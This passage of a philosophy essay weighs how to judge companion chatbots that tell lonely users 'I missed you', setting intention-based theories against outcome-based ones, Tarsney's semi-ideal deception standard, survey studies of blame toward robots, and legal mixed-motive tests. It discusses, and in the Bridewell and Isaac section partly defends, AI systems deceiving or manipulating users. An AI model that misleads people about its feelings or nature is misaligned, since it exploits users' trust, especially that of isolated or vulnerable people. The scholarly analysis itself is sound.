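4. there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Michael Walzer, who wrote about the ethics of war, added that the person must accept some risk or sacrifice to keep the harm small. In the usual example, the doctrine forbids a terror bomber from killing civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, but it may allow a tactical bomber to destroy a military target even if he foresees that the blast will kill just as many civilians.

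If the bad effect is a user's false belief, the exploitative company fails the second and third conditions, because it uses that belief to get the money. The kind company fails them too if users sleep better only because they think the chatbot cares about them. A company that wrote the line as fiction and merely foresaw that a few users would take it literally can meet the first three conditions. It would still have to show that the enjoyment is worth the confusion, and take easy precautions such as reminding users that the character has no feelings. If it refused to take them, one might suspect that it intended the false belief.

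Coeckelbergh's *Are emotional robots deceptive?* suggests that designers of humanlike robots aim less to deceive people than to get them to communicate naturally with the robot. That may well be true, but if the designers are counting on people to think that the robot has feelings, they intend that belief as a means to natural communication.

The careless company is harder to judge because the doctrine concerns effects that people foresee. Nobody there intended the false belief, so the second condition is met. But the belief brought in the extra money at both companies, so both products fail the third condition if it concerns actual causes. If it concerns the makers' plan, as defenders of the doctrine normally intend, only the exploitative company fails. On the fourth condition, the careless company had no reason for allowing the confusion because it didn't know about it. The doctrine therefore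 neither condemns its product as a deception nor clears it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that a harm is permissible merely because nobody intended it.

On the philosopher Warren Quinn's account, the exploitative company can't defend itself by arguing that it didn't intend its users' belief to be false. The company needed users to believe that the chatbot missed them, but the plan would have worked just as well if it really had, so a lawyer could call the falsehood a regrettable side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Critics can nearly always describe what a person intended so narrowly that the harm falls outside it. Quinn proposed asking instead whether someone deliberately involves people in a plan that works precisely through their involvement, and harms them by it, even if the harm itself isn't useful. The company does this, because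 its plan works through what its users believe.

Quinn thought such involvement could be justified, but only by a greater benefit than a side effect would need. This makes his version more plausible when applied to deception, since hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to mislead a friend about a surprise party.

Another problem is that people's moral views affect whether they call something intended. Research by Joshua Knobe supports this. Suppose a driver diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. People may say that the driver meant to kill the workman, but call the same death a side effect if diverting the trolley saves five people. So someone who already dislikes companion chatbots may be too quick to conclude that a company meant its users to be mistaken, and then cite that intention as the reason for the dislike.

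### Ill will and dishonesty

Intention seems to matter more directly to blame. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, traced blame to feelings such as resentment and gratitude, which respond to whether other people show us goodwill. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of malice, but I will resent it much less. Excuses work by changing what we think of the person's will. Hieronymi explains in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* that when we learn somebody was innocently ignorant, we see that "the will was not ill".

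The staff of the exploitative company have no such excuse. The careless company can use it only if its ignorance is innocent. Strawson expects us to resent someone who treads on our hand in contemptuous disregard of our existence, as well as someone who does it out of malice. A company that sells friendship to lonely people without considering how they will interpret it could be guilty of similar disregard, depending on why nobody considered it. Two friends who built a chatbot as a hobby and had never heard of anyone taking one seriously may have made an honest oversight. But if managers cancelled the user interviews to meet a launch date, their ignorance shows how little they cared about the users.

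A user who learns the truth may feel that the chatbot betrayed her. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Strawson explain that we don't resent very young children because we don't take their actions to show a lack of goodwill. For the same reason, she should direct her resentment at the company, unless the chatbot has a will of its own. Strawson's account does not say whether either company may sell its product.

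Virtue ethics judges people by their lasting traits, and honesty involves more than not telling lies. Aristotle's truthful person tells the truth even when nothing depends on it. An honest shopkeeper tells a customer that she has paid twice, even though he said nothing to confuse her, because he cares whether she has the facts right and doesn't want to profit from her mistake. The exploitative staff lack this trait entirely. The careless staff may never have told a lie at work, but they didn't care enough to find out what their users believed. Someone who thinks honesty covers only deliberate misrepresentation would say the careless staff lacked diligence rather than honesty.

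Virtue accounts also provide a way to judge the product, because many of them define a right act as one that a virtuous person would characteristically do. An honest designer writing for lonely people would ask who might believe "I missed you", and would change the line or explain it. Neither company did this, so both releases can count as wrong under this approach, even though the people behind them are judged differently.

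### Thomson and Scanlon's objection

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought philosophers had confused whether an act is permissible with whether the person doing it is at fault. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She then imagines telling him that it depends on whether his aim is to destroy the factory or to kill the children. "What a queer performance this would be!" she writes, and asks whether anyone can really think the pilot should decide by looking inward.

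A company's ethics adviser could face the same question. A product manager might ask whether the chatbot may say "I missed you", and the adviser might reply that it may if the manager hopes to entertain people but not if the manager hopes to fool them. The manager would surely expect the adviser to discuss the users, including how many of them live alone and whether they will understand that the character is fictional.

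Thomson's other example is Alfred, who wants his sick wife to die. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may give it to her, since she needs it to live, although he will be gravely at fault for doing so in order to kill her. People can also do wrong without being at fault. She concludes that neither fault nor intention affects whether someone may do a thing, and suspects that those who disagree think of morality as merely a set of instructions for being a good person.

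She also doubts that using people is especially bad. A man working on a subway track could save himself from a train by pushing a colleague in front of it to stop it, or by forcing his way into the alcove where the colleague is standing, which would crush the colleague. Only the first uses the colleague, but Thomson thinks they are equally bad. In the second, the man acts as if his colleague were not there, which is no more respectful. The careless company treated its lonelier users in much the same way, which counts against Kant's suggestion that their main complaint should be that they were used.

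Scanlon's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000) explains why intention looks more important than it is. Suppose someone breaks a promise to make money. Looking back, we criticise him for treating his own profit as a good enough reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he shouldn't break it, we would have said "because you promised", and not mentioned the profit. The promise makes the act wrong, and the profit motive shows what was faulty in his thinking. Terror bombing, on this view, is wrong because of the rules of war, not the pilot's state of mind. Those rules allow deadly force only against military targets, and bombing civilians to frighten them does not meet that condition.

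For the chatbots, the relevant principle might be that nobody should make software claim affection for isolated people without making clear that it feels none, because many will believe the claim and some will be hurt. Those reasons apply equally to both companies, so either both may release the product or neither may. The exploitative company's greed is a bad reason to release it, but doesn't add to the reasons against releasing it. *intention and impermissibility* (2007), a blog post on Scanlon's view, uses negligence as a test. If we replace a malicious person with a negligent one and the act is still wrong, then malice wasn't what made it wrong. Comparing the two companies is a version of this test.

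Scanlon thinks intention matters. His *Moral Dimensions* (2008) separates an act's permissibility from its meaning, which is the significance it has for the people involved, given the person's reasons for doing it. Pomona College's *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019), a set of class notes, gives the example of someone who phones an ailing grandfather only to stop his mother nagging. Something is wrong with the call, but the remedy is to phone in a better spirit rather than not to phone. Similarly, if "I missed you" were harmless, the exploitative company could keep using the phrase and improve its motives.

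The theories disagree about the products more than they disagree about the people.

| Account | Exploitative company's product | Careless company's product | The makers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kant | Wrong to release, because the message is a lie | Not a lie | The exploitative staff lied and must answer for whatever follows; the careless staff did not lie |
| Double effect | Wrong to release, or at least much harder to justify | Neither condemned nor cleared | Mainly a doctrine about acts, so no separate verdict |
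| Quality of will | No verdict | No verdict | The exploitative staff deserve resentment; the careless staff deserve less, or none if their ignorance was innocent |
| Honesty as a virtue | An honest designer would not release it | An honest designer would have checked, then changed it | The exploitative staff are dishonest; the careless staff care too little about the truth |
| Thomson and Scanlon | Permissible only if the careless company's is | Permissible only if the exploitative company's is | The exploitative staff are more at fault |

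### What defenders of intention reply

McMahan (2009) defended the relevance of intention in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, though he thought the doctrine of double effect had probably become a minority view among moral philosophers. He thinks Thomson's example of the pilot misrepresents the doctrine. People usually work out what is permissible before they form an intention, so they don't inspect their intentions to find out what they may do. A pilot who already plans to kill the children is instead asking whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*, and McMahan would tell him no. A product manager who already plans to profit from loneliness could get the same answer, but she might still be free to release the product for a better reason.

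Quinn held that people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harms than against merely foreseen ones. The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that victims have no right that a person act only for good reasons, since the reasons make no difference to what happens to them. McMahan answers with a case in which something other than the outcome clearly matters. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. A bystander may let it happen, because she could prevent it only by firing a gun that would break several of her own bones. Suppose she shot the man first, to keep the murderer from damaging organs that she wants to go to people who need transplants. He would have died at about the same time anyway, and Kamm's argument seems to imply that he has no complaint, but most people would say that he has a right not to be shot. McMahan suggests that if a right can depend on whether someone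 kills or merely lets die, it might depend on intention too.

The comparison is limited because shooting a man and standing by are visibly different acts, while people at the two companies might be seen doing the same thing, typing the same line.

Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, argues that intention determines what kind of act some acts are. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of the first round of a talent contest. It's true, and they would have found out eventually, but I say it purely to humiliate you. Scanlon could criticize what I did because I'm likely to bully you again, or because I took advantage of your vulnerability, but Lillehammer thinks neither explains the wrong as well as the fact that I was humiliating you. Whether a company is exploiting lonely people may also depend on its intention. If so, the two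 companies did different things even though they released the same code. Scanlon could still ask what the word "exploiting" adds to the reasons for leaving the line out.

Liao's *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* (2012) also challenges Thomson's examples, arguing that the standard cases of acting permissibly with bad intentions contain confounding factors. Alfred's case seems to have an obvious one, since his wife will die unless he gives her the medicine. A need that urgent could outweigh even a real objection to his intention. Nobody will die if a company leaves "I missed you" out of its chatbot, so a bad intention might make including it impermissible, even if it can't make Alfred's act impermissible.

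### Scanlon's own exceptions

Scanlon allows that intention sometimes affects permissibility, and his examples are close to companion chatbots. In the 2000 paper, he imagines pouring out his troubles to an apparently sympathetic friend who finds them ludicrous and plans to turn them into a comic novel. If the friend could easily end the conversation, he is wrong to let it go on, even if he never writes the book. The speaker confides only because he assumes that the friend is sympathetic, and the friend lets him continue on that false assumption. The intention matters because it makes the assumption false, but Scanlon insists that it isn't what makes the friend's conduct wrong "at the most basic level".

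According to Lillehammer, the 2008 book divides such cases into two kinds. In expression cases, people present themselves as having motives they lack, like someone who pretends to worry about a rich relative's health in order to inherit. In expectation cases, someone enters a relationship only because they assume the other person has certain motives, as when the relative is generous because she believes the concern is real. Both rest on a more basic duty not to mislead people about one's intentions or take advantage of their mistakes about them.

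This gives Scanlon a way to distinguish between the two chatbots. A lonely user may assume that the people who made the app aren't trying to exploit her, which is true of the careless company but false of the exploitative one. The exploitative company's users therefore have a second false belief, and many of them would not confide in the app or pay for it if they knew the company's intent. Its product can then be impermissible for a reason that doesn't apply to the careless company's, even though both chatbots send the same messages.

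How far this applies depends on what users assume. Someone who buys a sofa probably doesn't care why the manufacturer made it. Someone who tells an app about her divorce, after reading an advertisement that promises a friend, is more likely to be relying on the company's goodwill. A user who already thinks all technology companies are after her money doesn't assume goodwill, so the company can't betray that assumption.

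The 2008 book also gives intentions predictive significance, since what people want is evidence of what they will do. When the exploitative company learns that 2,000 users believe the message, it will probably write more like it, while the careless company might apologise and remove the message. This difference is a reason to supervise the exploitative company more closely, even while the products are identical.

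But the careless company can't stay ignorant for long, because users will write to ask whether the chatbot was sad while they were on holiday. Staff who read those messages and leave the line in are knowingly letting people confide under a false assumption, much as the would-be novelist does, even if they never meant to exploit anyone.

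## Can the effects on users settle the question alone?

At both the exploitative company and the careless one, 300 users gradually stopped seeing their friends. Someone who judges a deception only by its effects has no reason to treat the two products differently. They also don't need to find out what the writers were thinking when they typed "I missed you," which is a large practical advantage. But a person can judge by actual results, by the results to expect in advance, or by the results of a general rule, and these methods lead to different verdicts in some fairly ordinary cases.

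### Results, expected results and rules

Act consequentialism, in its simplest form, holds that an act is right if nothing else the person could have done would have had better results. If "I missed you" raised the average user's wellbeing by 0.4 units, but "Welcome back! How did your sister's operation go?" would have raised it by 0.6, the first message was wrong even though it did some good. On this view, a company that defends a deceptive message by pointing to its happy users also has to show that an honest message wouldn't have made them happier.

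Nobody knows the actual results on the day of release, so many consequentialists judge by expected results instead. This standard also covers a company that tries to keep its expected harm low by not looking for any, because choosing not to look is itself an act with expected results. Suppose a team thinks a message has a 90% chance of doing 3,000 units of good overall and a 10% chance of doing 20,000 units of harm. The expected value of releasing it is 0.9 × 3,000 − 0.1 × 20,000 = +700, which looks acceptable. If a trial could show in advance which outcome to expect, the team could release the message only in the good case, raising the expected value to 0.9 × 3,000 = 2,700. The trial is therefore worth running if its own downsides total less than 2,000 units. A team that skips such a trial has chosen wrongly, even if the message turns out to be harmless.

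Rule consequentialists judge rules by their results, and acts by whether they follow the best rules. Suppose a rule lets companies deceive users whenever they judge that it will help, and they are right 70% of the time. If a helpful deception does one unit of good and a mistaken one does four units of harm, the average result is a net harm of half a unit per deception (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5). A ban would do better, even though most of the deceptions it prevented would have helped.

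The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused people who follow a rule in such cases of "rule worship". If a company knows that a particular lie will help, why should it obey a rule that exists only because lies usually don't? One answer is that companies that profit from a lie will too often be sure that it helps. A rule that made an exception for every company that felt sure would be no different from the permissive rule.

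Intention can also matter indirectly, through rules. Intentions help to predict behaviour, as Scanlon says, so a rule that punishes deliberate exploitation more heavily than carelessness may prevent more harm than one that ignores the difference. On this view, intent matters only as a means of preventing harm, and a legislature should drop it from the rule if it stops being useful.

### Robots that tell useful lies

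A ban on all deception would also forbid lies that most people consider harmless or kind. Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, and Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, think that robots will need to tell some of these. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Isaac said that we usually call an act deceptive only if we disapprove of it. If deception just means trying to misdirect someone or give them a false belief, then people do it all day, for example by praising a colleague's haircut or feigning interest in his favourite team. Isaac thinks the purpose of the compliment is to show that colleagues care about each other, which it does whether or not the speaker likes the haircut.

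Bridewell and Isaac, in *Reasoning About Deceit*, describe how a machine could represent deception. Ordinary speech follows standing norms, such as being truthful, polite, brief and relevant. A machine could rank these as goals and look for the reply that satisfies as many of them as possible. When Will, who can't sing, asks his friend Alistair, "Am I a great singer?", Alistair may rank politeness above truth. Deception proper happens when an ulterior motive outranks the standing norms, as when a car salesman cares more about selling the car than about telling the truth. That motive can be an intention to deceive, but it doesn't have to be. The machine would also need to represent what other people believe and want to tell a lie from an honest mistake.

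In their most persuasive example, Kant's murderer asks a robot where his victim is. The first of the science-fiction writer Asimov's laws forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The robot could send the murderer the wrong way if it can lie, but otherwise it can only stay silent. One of them, Isaac, also has an unusual explanation for why the computer HAL kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had to hide the mission's true purpose, and Isaac thinks the crew died because nobody had taught it to lie properly.

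This is a good argument against building robots that can never deceive anyone, but it leaves open which deceptions to allow. The goal that outranks truthfulness could be saving a victim, selling a car, or renewing a subscription. Bridewell and Isaac use motive to identify deception, but they defend particular deceptions mostly by their social benefits, so someone still has to check whether those benefits are real.

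The benefits may also shrink when a machine repeats the lie. A compliment on a haircut means something partly because friends sometimes say nothing. If an office robot praised every haircut, people would soon ignore it. Bridewell says that nobody is forced to believe what they are told, and that listeners weigh the source and the context. That is a fair description of an office colleague, but it is less convincing for a resident with dementia, or for a user whose main evidence about a chatbot's feelings is what the chatbot tells her.

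### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

An effect-based account can also judge a message by what it does to people's beliefs rather than their happiness. Tarsney (2024) proposes such a standard in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, and argues that it should be stricter than the one we apply to each other. We tolerate a lawyer who says "I am confident that you will find my client innocent" because we expect lawyers to talk like that, and because people are roughly equal in their ability to fool one another. But AI systems can tailor messages to millions of people at once, and may learn to mislead them without saying anything we would call dishonest in a person.

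On Tarsney's definition, a statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. In these conditions, she has been given all the relevant information available to humanity, for example on the public internet, and has had enough time to think about the question, given its difficulty. Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions, so researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and ask them what they think.

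Suppose a user returns to a companion app after three days and asks, "Did you miss me?" It replies, "Yes, it was so lonely here without you." To apply the standard, an evaluator would go through these steps, here with invented numbers:

1. Choose the question. Here it is whether the chatbot felt anything about her absence.
2. Find her starting belief. Before the reply, she thinks there is a 20% chance that it did.
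3. Find the belief she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. After reading how such apps work, hearing the arguments about machine feelings and taking a weekend to think, she settles on 2%.
4. Find her belief after the reply. It is now 50%.
5. Compare the distances. She was 18 percentage points from her semi-ideal belief and is now 48 points from it, so the reply was deceptive for her.

Tarsney suggests that Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, could handle more complicated questions. In this example, the divergence from her semi-ideal belief to her actual belief rises from about 0.15 to 0.60. If the app had replied, "No, nothing runs between our chats, but I have my notes from Tuesday", and her belief had fallen to 5%, the reply would have moved her closer to the semi-ideal belief and so would not have been deceptive.

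The same reply may also be manipulative, which Tarsney defines in terms of choices. If she had planned to go to bed and the reply kept her chatting for another hour, the test is whether she would regard that as the worse choice once she was informed and had thought about it. The reply could be manipulative even if she knew the app was designed to keep her chatting, since people can be manipulated by advertisements they recognise as advertisements.

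Like Sharkey and Sharkey, Tarsney leaves the deceiver's intentions out of the definition, partly because it is hard to establish what, if anything, an AI system believes or intends. With other people, we can rely on introspection and thousands of years of shared experience, but we have neither for language models. We also can't always use a human's intention as a substitute. When a model invents a slander about a real person, or writes a misleading text message for a political campaign that no one on the campaign has read, there may be no human who meant to deceive.

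Tarsney's more important reason is that a system that persuades people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. He allows that its inner workings could help predict its behaviour, because a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances. They might also matter to whether the system itself deserves blame. So he gives a good reason for leaving mental states out of the definition of deception, but not for ignoring them.

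Tarsney rejects the view that a statement is deceptive if it makes people believe something false, or manipulative if it makes them do something bad for them. This view may seem simpler, but it would allow a system to mislead people for their own good. For example, a system might hide evidence about vaccine side effects in case people overreacted to it and rejected the evidence that vaccines are safe. It might also exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get people to exercise. To separate kind deceptions like these from malign ones, the developer or the regulator would in practice have to make controversial judgments about what is rational and what is good. Tarsney thinks there is generally no need for paternalism where these judgments aren't controversial.

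The drawback of Tarsney's standard is that informed people can still be wrong. Some people who think ChatGPT is conscious might still think so after reading everything available. Telling such a user "it was so lonely here" might move her closer to the belief she would endorse, so the statement would not be deceptive by that standard even if the chatbot felt nothing. Someone who thinks deception is about truth will find this hard to accept. But the alternative is for an evaluator to decide whether chatbots have feelings, then mark users' answers against that decision.

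The standard also takes a lot of work to apply. Tarsney estimates that evaluating one model properly would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies can easily produce many variants of each. He therefore suggests training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add context to them, and requiring companies to disclose which model and prompt produced a piece of text.

### A deception that nobody discovers

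Suppose an elderly woman uses a companion app for the last two years of her life. She believes it misses her, sleeps better as a result, and sees her friends as often as before. She never finds out that it felt nothing. If the only effects that count are pleasant and unpleasant experiences, deceiving her only benefited her. Many people would still say that something was wrong with the deception, which is a standard objection to judging by effects.

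A consequentialist can reply that experiences aren't the only effects that matter. Thomas Nagel argued in his essay on death that betrayal can be bad for someone who never learns of it. He thought that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because the betrayal was already bad for us. If the woman wanted to be cared about and believed she was, she didn't get what she wanted, even if she slept well. This reply seems right about her, but it makes the verdict depend on what she cared about. If she would have laughed on learning the truth and kept chatting, it is hard to say what she lost.

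A company also can't know in advance that no one will find out. The woman's grandson might explain the app to her, or the company might discontinue it and email users to say so. Even if each user is unlikely to find out, some of 10,000 users probably will, so a deception that harmed nobody may still have been a bad risk. A rule consequentialist would add that if companies told such lies whenever they expected to get away with them, nobody could rely on what a chatbot says about itself.

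These replies cover most real cases, but they don't quite answer the objection. Someone who thinks the woman was wronged probably doesn't mean that the company took a risk with her feelings or weakened public trust in chatbots. Tarsney's standard comes closer, since it counts the message as deceptive whether or not she finds out. But it does this by treating the distortion of her beliefs as the effect that matters, and a defender of Kant might say this concedes the point.

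### Luck and harm that nobody could foresee

Suppose two developers each spend eight weeks testing "I missed you" on 500 volunteers, get the same reassuring results and release it on the same day. A year later, the first developer's users are fine. But an online group for recently widowed people happened to recommend the second developer's app, and 300 of the group's members have stopped seeing their friends. If we judge by actual results, the first developer acted rightly and the second wrongly, though they did the same things.

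Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem, known as moral luck, famous in the 1970s. Nagel pointed out that we think people are answerable only for what they can control, yet we judge a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian much more harshly than one who swerves onto an empty pavement. He saw no easy way to give up either idea. Williams was interested in how luck looks to the person who acted. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own feels something that a bystander doesn't, which Williams called agent-regret. We would think less of the driver if he didn't feel it.

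Someone who judges by actual results can say that the second developer did the wrong thing but deserves no blame for it. This view is consistent but gives developers little guidance. Judging by expected results works better here, since it gives both developers the same verdict. It also condemns a developer who tested nothing and avoided bad results because the users happened to be sceptical.

Even so, the lorry driver's case suggests that the second developer has a remaining responsibility. It should write to the widowed users, explain what the app is and try to help them, whereas the first developer has nobody to write to. If the second developer's staff just said "we ran the tests", they would be overlooking this responsibility, even if the release was justified.

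Both developers knew that some users might withdraw from their friends. Other harms are so odd that no reasonable test would look for them. For example, a year after the release, a phone maker's update might start reading notifications aloud. A user's husband might hear "I missed you" at dinner, conclude that she is having an affair and move out. If actual results decide the matter, sending her that message would have been wrong, even though the developer could not have foreseen the harm.

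Consequentialists often reply that their theory states what makes an act right, and that people need a different method for deciding what to do. A doctor can accept that the right treatment is whichever one will cure the patient, and still prescribe the one that usually works. On the version of the theory that judges acts by their expected results, the developer did nothing wrong. The husband's mistake still did damage, but that bears on whether anyone should compensate the couple.

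Kant's householder answers the murderer once, but a company decides every day whether to keep sending the message. It can say "nobody could have known" about the first few couples, but not about the hundredth, because by then it will have heard from its users, as the careless company did.

### How people judge machines

One well-known study of public opinion seems to favour judging machines by their effects. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing, such as accidentally digging up a grave with an excavator or failing to warn a town about a tsunami. They concluded that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes".

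In the chapter *Moral Functions*, they used more than 27,000 responses to model how wrong an action seemed (*W*) from how harmful (*H*) and how intentional (*I*) it seemed, all on scales from 0 to 1. Leaving out the constant, one version of the model is:

- for humans, *W* = 0.182*H* − 0.163*I* + 0.513*HI*
- for machines, *W* = 0.345*H* − 0.168*I* + 0.303*HI*

The last term captures how much worse a harm seems when it also seems intentional. For a harmful action (*H* = 0.8), raising the intention from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the predicted wrongness by about 0.15 for a human but only 0.04 for a machine. This also helps explain why participants judged machines more harshly for accidents. They tended to excuse a driver whose car hit someone after a tree fell, but were less willing to excuse a self-driving car.

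The data are less clear-cut than the slogan. For both humans and machines, perceived harm alone explained over 40% of the variation in judgments, while perceived intention alone explained at most 2%. Intention mattered mainly in combination with harm. The researchers also call one of their assumptions "heroic" because their model treats ratings of perceived harm and intention as inputs, even though telling people that the actor was a machine changed those ratings.

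Other experiments used moral dilemmas. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed robots more for failing to do it. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found the same pattern of blame in Japan and the United States. But people don't always seem to want machines to maximise good results. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a set of eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident.

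More recent studies have found less difference in how people judge humans and robots, and more in how they judge robots and their makers. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 American adults a story about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. When the person at the switch was a repairman, 71.1% thought diverting the train was permissible, and the figure for a robot was the same. It fell to 61.8% when participants were told that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. When asked about the engineers, 62.9% thought it was permissible for them to program the robot to divert the train. Chen and Xie also report that, in thirteen studies published in 2025, Malle and colleagues found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing.

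Two studies dealt with deception directly. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) told 333 people about Ken, a hotel receptionist who thinks the manager is in her office but tells a guest she is out. Some participants were told that Ken was a human, and others that he was an advanced robot. When the statement was false, 92% said Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. In another version, the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement happened to be true. Most people still called it a lie (75% for the human and 64% for the robot, a difference that could be due to chance), though fewer than 20% thought he had deceived the guest.

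The human and the robot received about the same amount of blame, which doesn't fit the idea that people ignore a machine's intentions. But both got less blame when the statement happened to be true. Ken tried equally hard to mislead the guest in both versions, so the participants blamed him less because of luck.

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) tested Danaher's three types of robot deception on 498 people, each of whom read one of three stories. A robot carer tells Maria, who has Alzheimer's disease, that her dead husband will be home soon. A robot housekeeper secretly films a guest in a rented house. A robot shop assistant, which has no feelings, complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, and a worried colleague tells it to stop.

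| What the robot did | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told Maria that her husband would be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Secretly filmed a guest | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Complained of soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

People found the lie to Maria and the complaint of soreness almost equally deceptive, but their average approval differed by 62 points, so they didn't take "deceptive" to mean "wrong". Many justified the lie to Maria by saying that it spared her pain, as Bridewell and Isaac would. That answer could refer to the robot's aim or to the effect on her, and the experiment can't separate the two because the story contains both. The stories also differ in setting, who benefits and what is at stake, so the type of deception may not explain the results. To compare intent with effects, researchers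 would have to vary them separately, for example with one robot that lies to Maria out of kindness but upsets her, and another that lies for profit but comforts her.

The film story also shows that people judge the user as well as the machine when they can see who the user is. Of the 161 people who read it, 111 said that the owner or manager of the house was deceiving the guest too. In the other two stories, over 75% named nobody besides the robot. Kneer worries about the reverse, that blaming a robot for its lies lets the people who use it escape some of the blame they deserve.

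Almost all of these experiments used short stories about robots or other machines, and none asked people to judge a chatbot they had talked to for months. In one study that did include chatbots, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. They rated the AI systems low to moderate in mental agency and low in capacity for experience, but higher in moral agency, and these ratings varied between systems. Results about a mining robot may therefore be a poor guide to how people would judge a companion app.

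Even a perfect survey wouldn't show which moral judgments are correct, as Chen and Xie acknowledge. Their own results illustrate why. The sentence about engineers lowered approval by nine percentage points, even though participants could have worked out for themselves that somebody had programmed the robot. Perhaps it reminded them of something important that the other participants had overlooked, or perhaps it distracted them. To decide which, we need an argument about whether programming matters, which a survey can't provide. Hidalgo describes a similar problem in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, citing a study in which people judged a protester who threw a bottle more harshly if they disagreed with his politics.

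Even if people did judge machines by outcomes alone, that would not settle how to judge a developer. The staff who decide that a chatbot should say "I missed you" are human, so by Hidalgo's own slogan, people would judge them by their intentions.

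## How should a deceptive design be judged when its makers had mixed motives?

Staff are harder to judge by their intentions when they wanted several things at once. Suppose a third company builds a companion app both to relieve loneliness and to keep subscribers. At a meeting about the greeting "I missed you", staff learn that people in a trial felt less lonely after reading it and also renewed their subscriptions more often. Everyone likes both results, and the company releases the greeting.

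American courts often have to judge people who acted for both a permitted reason and a forbidden one. Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, compared how they do it across many areas of law. He counts over a thousand standards that courts could define, but finds only four in wide use:

1. Under the sole-motive test, people fail only if the forbidden reason was their only reason. Congress can't end convicts' social security benefits purely to punish them, but even a small budgetary reason will save the law.
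2. Under the dominant-motive test, they fail if the forbidden reason was the stronger one. Courts apply this to electoral districts that a legislature drew partly to isolate racial minorities and partly to protect incumbents.
3. Under the but-for test, they fail if they would not have acted without the forbidden reason. A public school that fires a teacher both for speaking out on a public issue and for making obscene gestures at students wins if it would have fired him for the gestures alone.
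4. Under the any-motive test, they fail if the forbidden reason played any part. A company that pays an agent commission partly to fill places in a Medicare-funded drug-treatment programme breaks the law, even if it mainly wanted tenants for its housing.

### One greeting, four tests

To apply these tests to the greeting, suppose it costs $100,000 and a company approves it if the company's reasons add up to at least that much. Verstein also treats motives as quantities that add up and lead to action once they pass a threshold, though he doesn't claim that minds literally work this way. The table shows five companies that approve the greeting. The second column gives the most each would spend purely to make users less lonely, and the third gives the most it would spend purely to keep subscribers.

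| Company | For users | For subscriptions | Sole motive | Dominant motive | But-for | Any motive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $0 | $130,000 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| B | $40,000 | $90,000 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| C | $80,000 | $50,000 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| D | $120,000 | $160,000 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| E | $120,000 | $30,000 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

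The dominant-motive test favours Company C, which cares more about its users than about subscriptions. But out of kindness alone, C would spend $20,000 less than the greeting costs, so it would have dropped a greeting that earned nothing. The but-for test therefore favours Company D, which cares more about subscriptions but would have paid for the greeting out of kindness anyway.

The sole-motive test seems too easy to pass, since almost any maker of companion apps can honestly point to some wish to help. The any-motive test is too hard to pass if the forbidden motive is just wanting subscribers. Businesses normally want to keep their customers, so even a company whose messages were all true would fail. It would be fairer to define the forbidden motive as wanting to keep subscribers who would leave if they knew the truth.

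The dominant-motive test's verdict can also depend on price. If Company E charged five times as much and lost no subscribers, the greeting might earn it $150,000 in subscriptions. E would then fail the test, even though the greeting would do exactly as much for users as before.

The but-for test avoids this problem, and outsiders can partly check whether a company passes by looking at how it treats features that help users but earn nothing, such as whether it kept a message that helped people sleep but had no effect on renewals. A damning email about revenue wouldn't be enough to fail a company under this test, because nobody can know whether one motive was necessary without measuring the other. Verstein (2018), in *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence*, makes a similar point about *Hunter v. Underwood*, a case about an Alabama provision that took the vote from people convicted of certain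 crimes, apparently to exclude both Black people and poor white people. The Supreme Court said that racism was a but-for motive, but no court had established how strong the other motive was. Verstein goes on to criticise the but-for test, which courts increasingly use.

### Kind motives and intended deceptions

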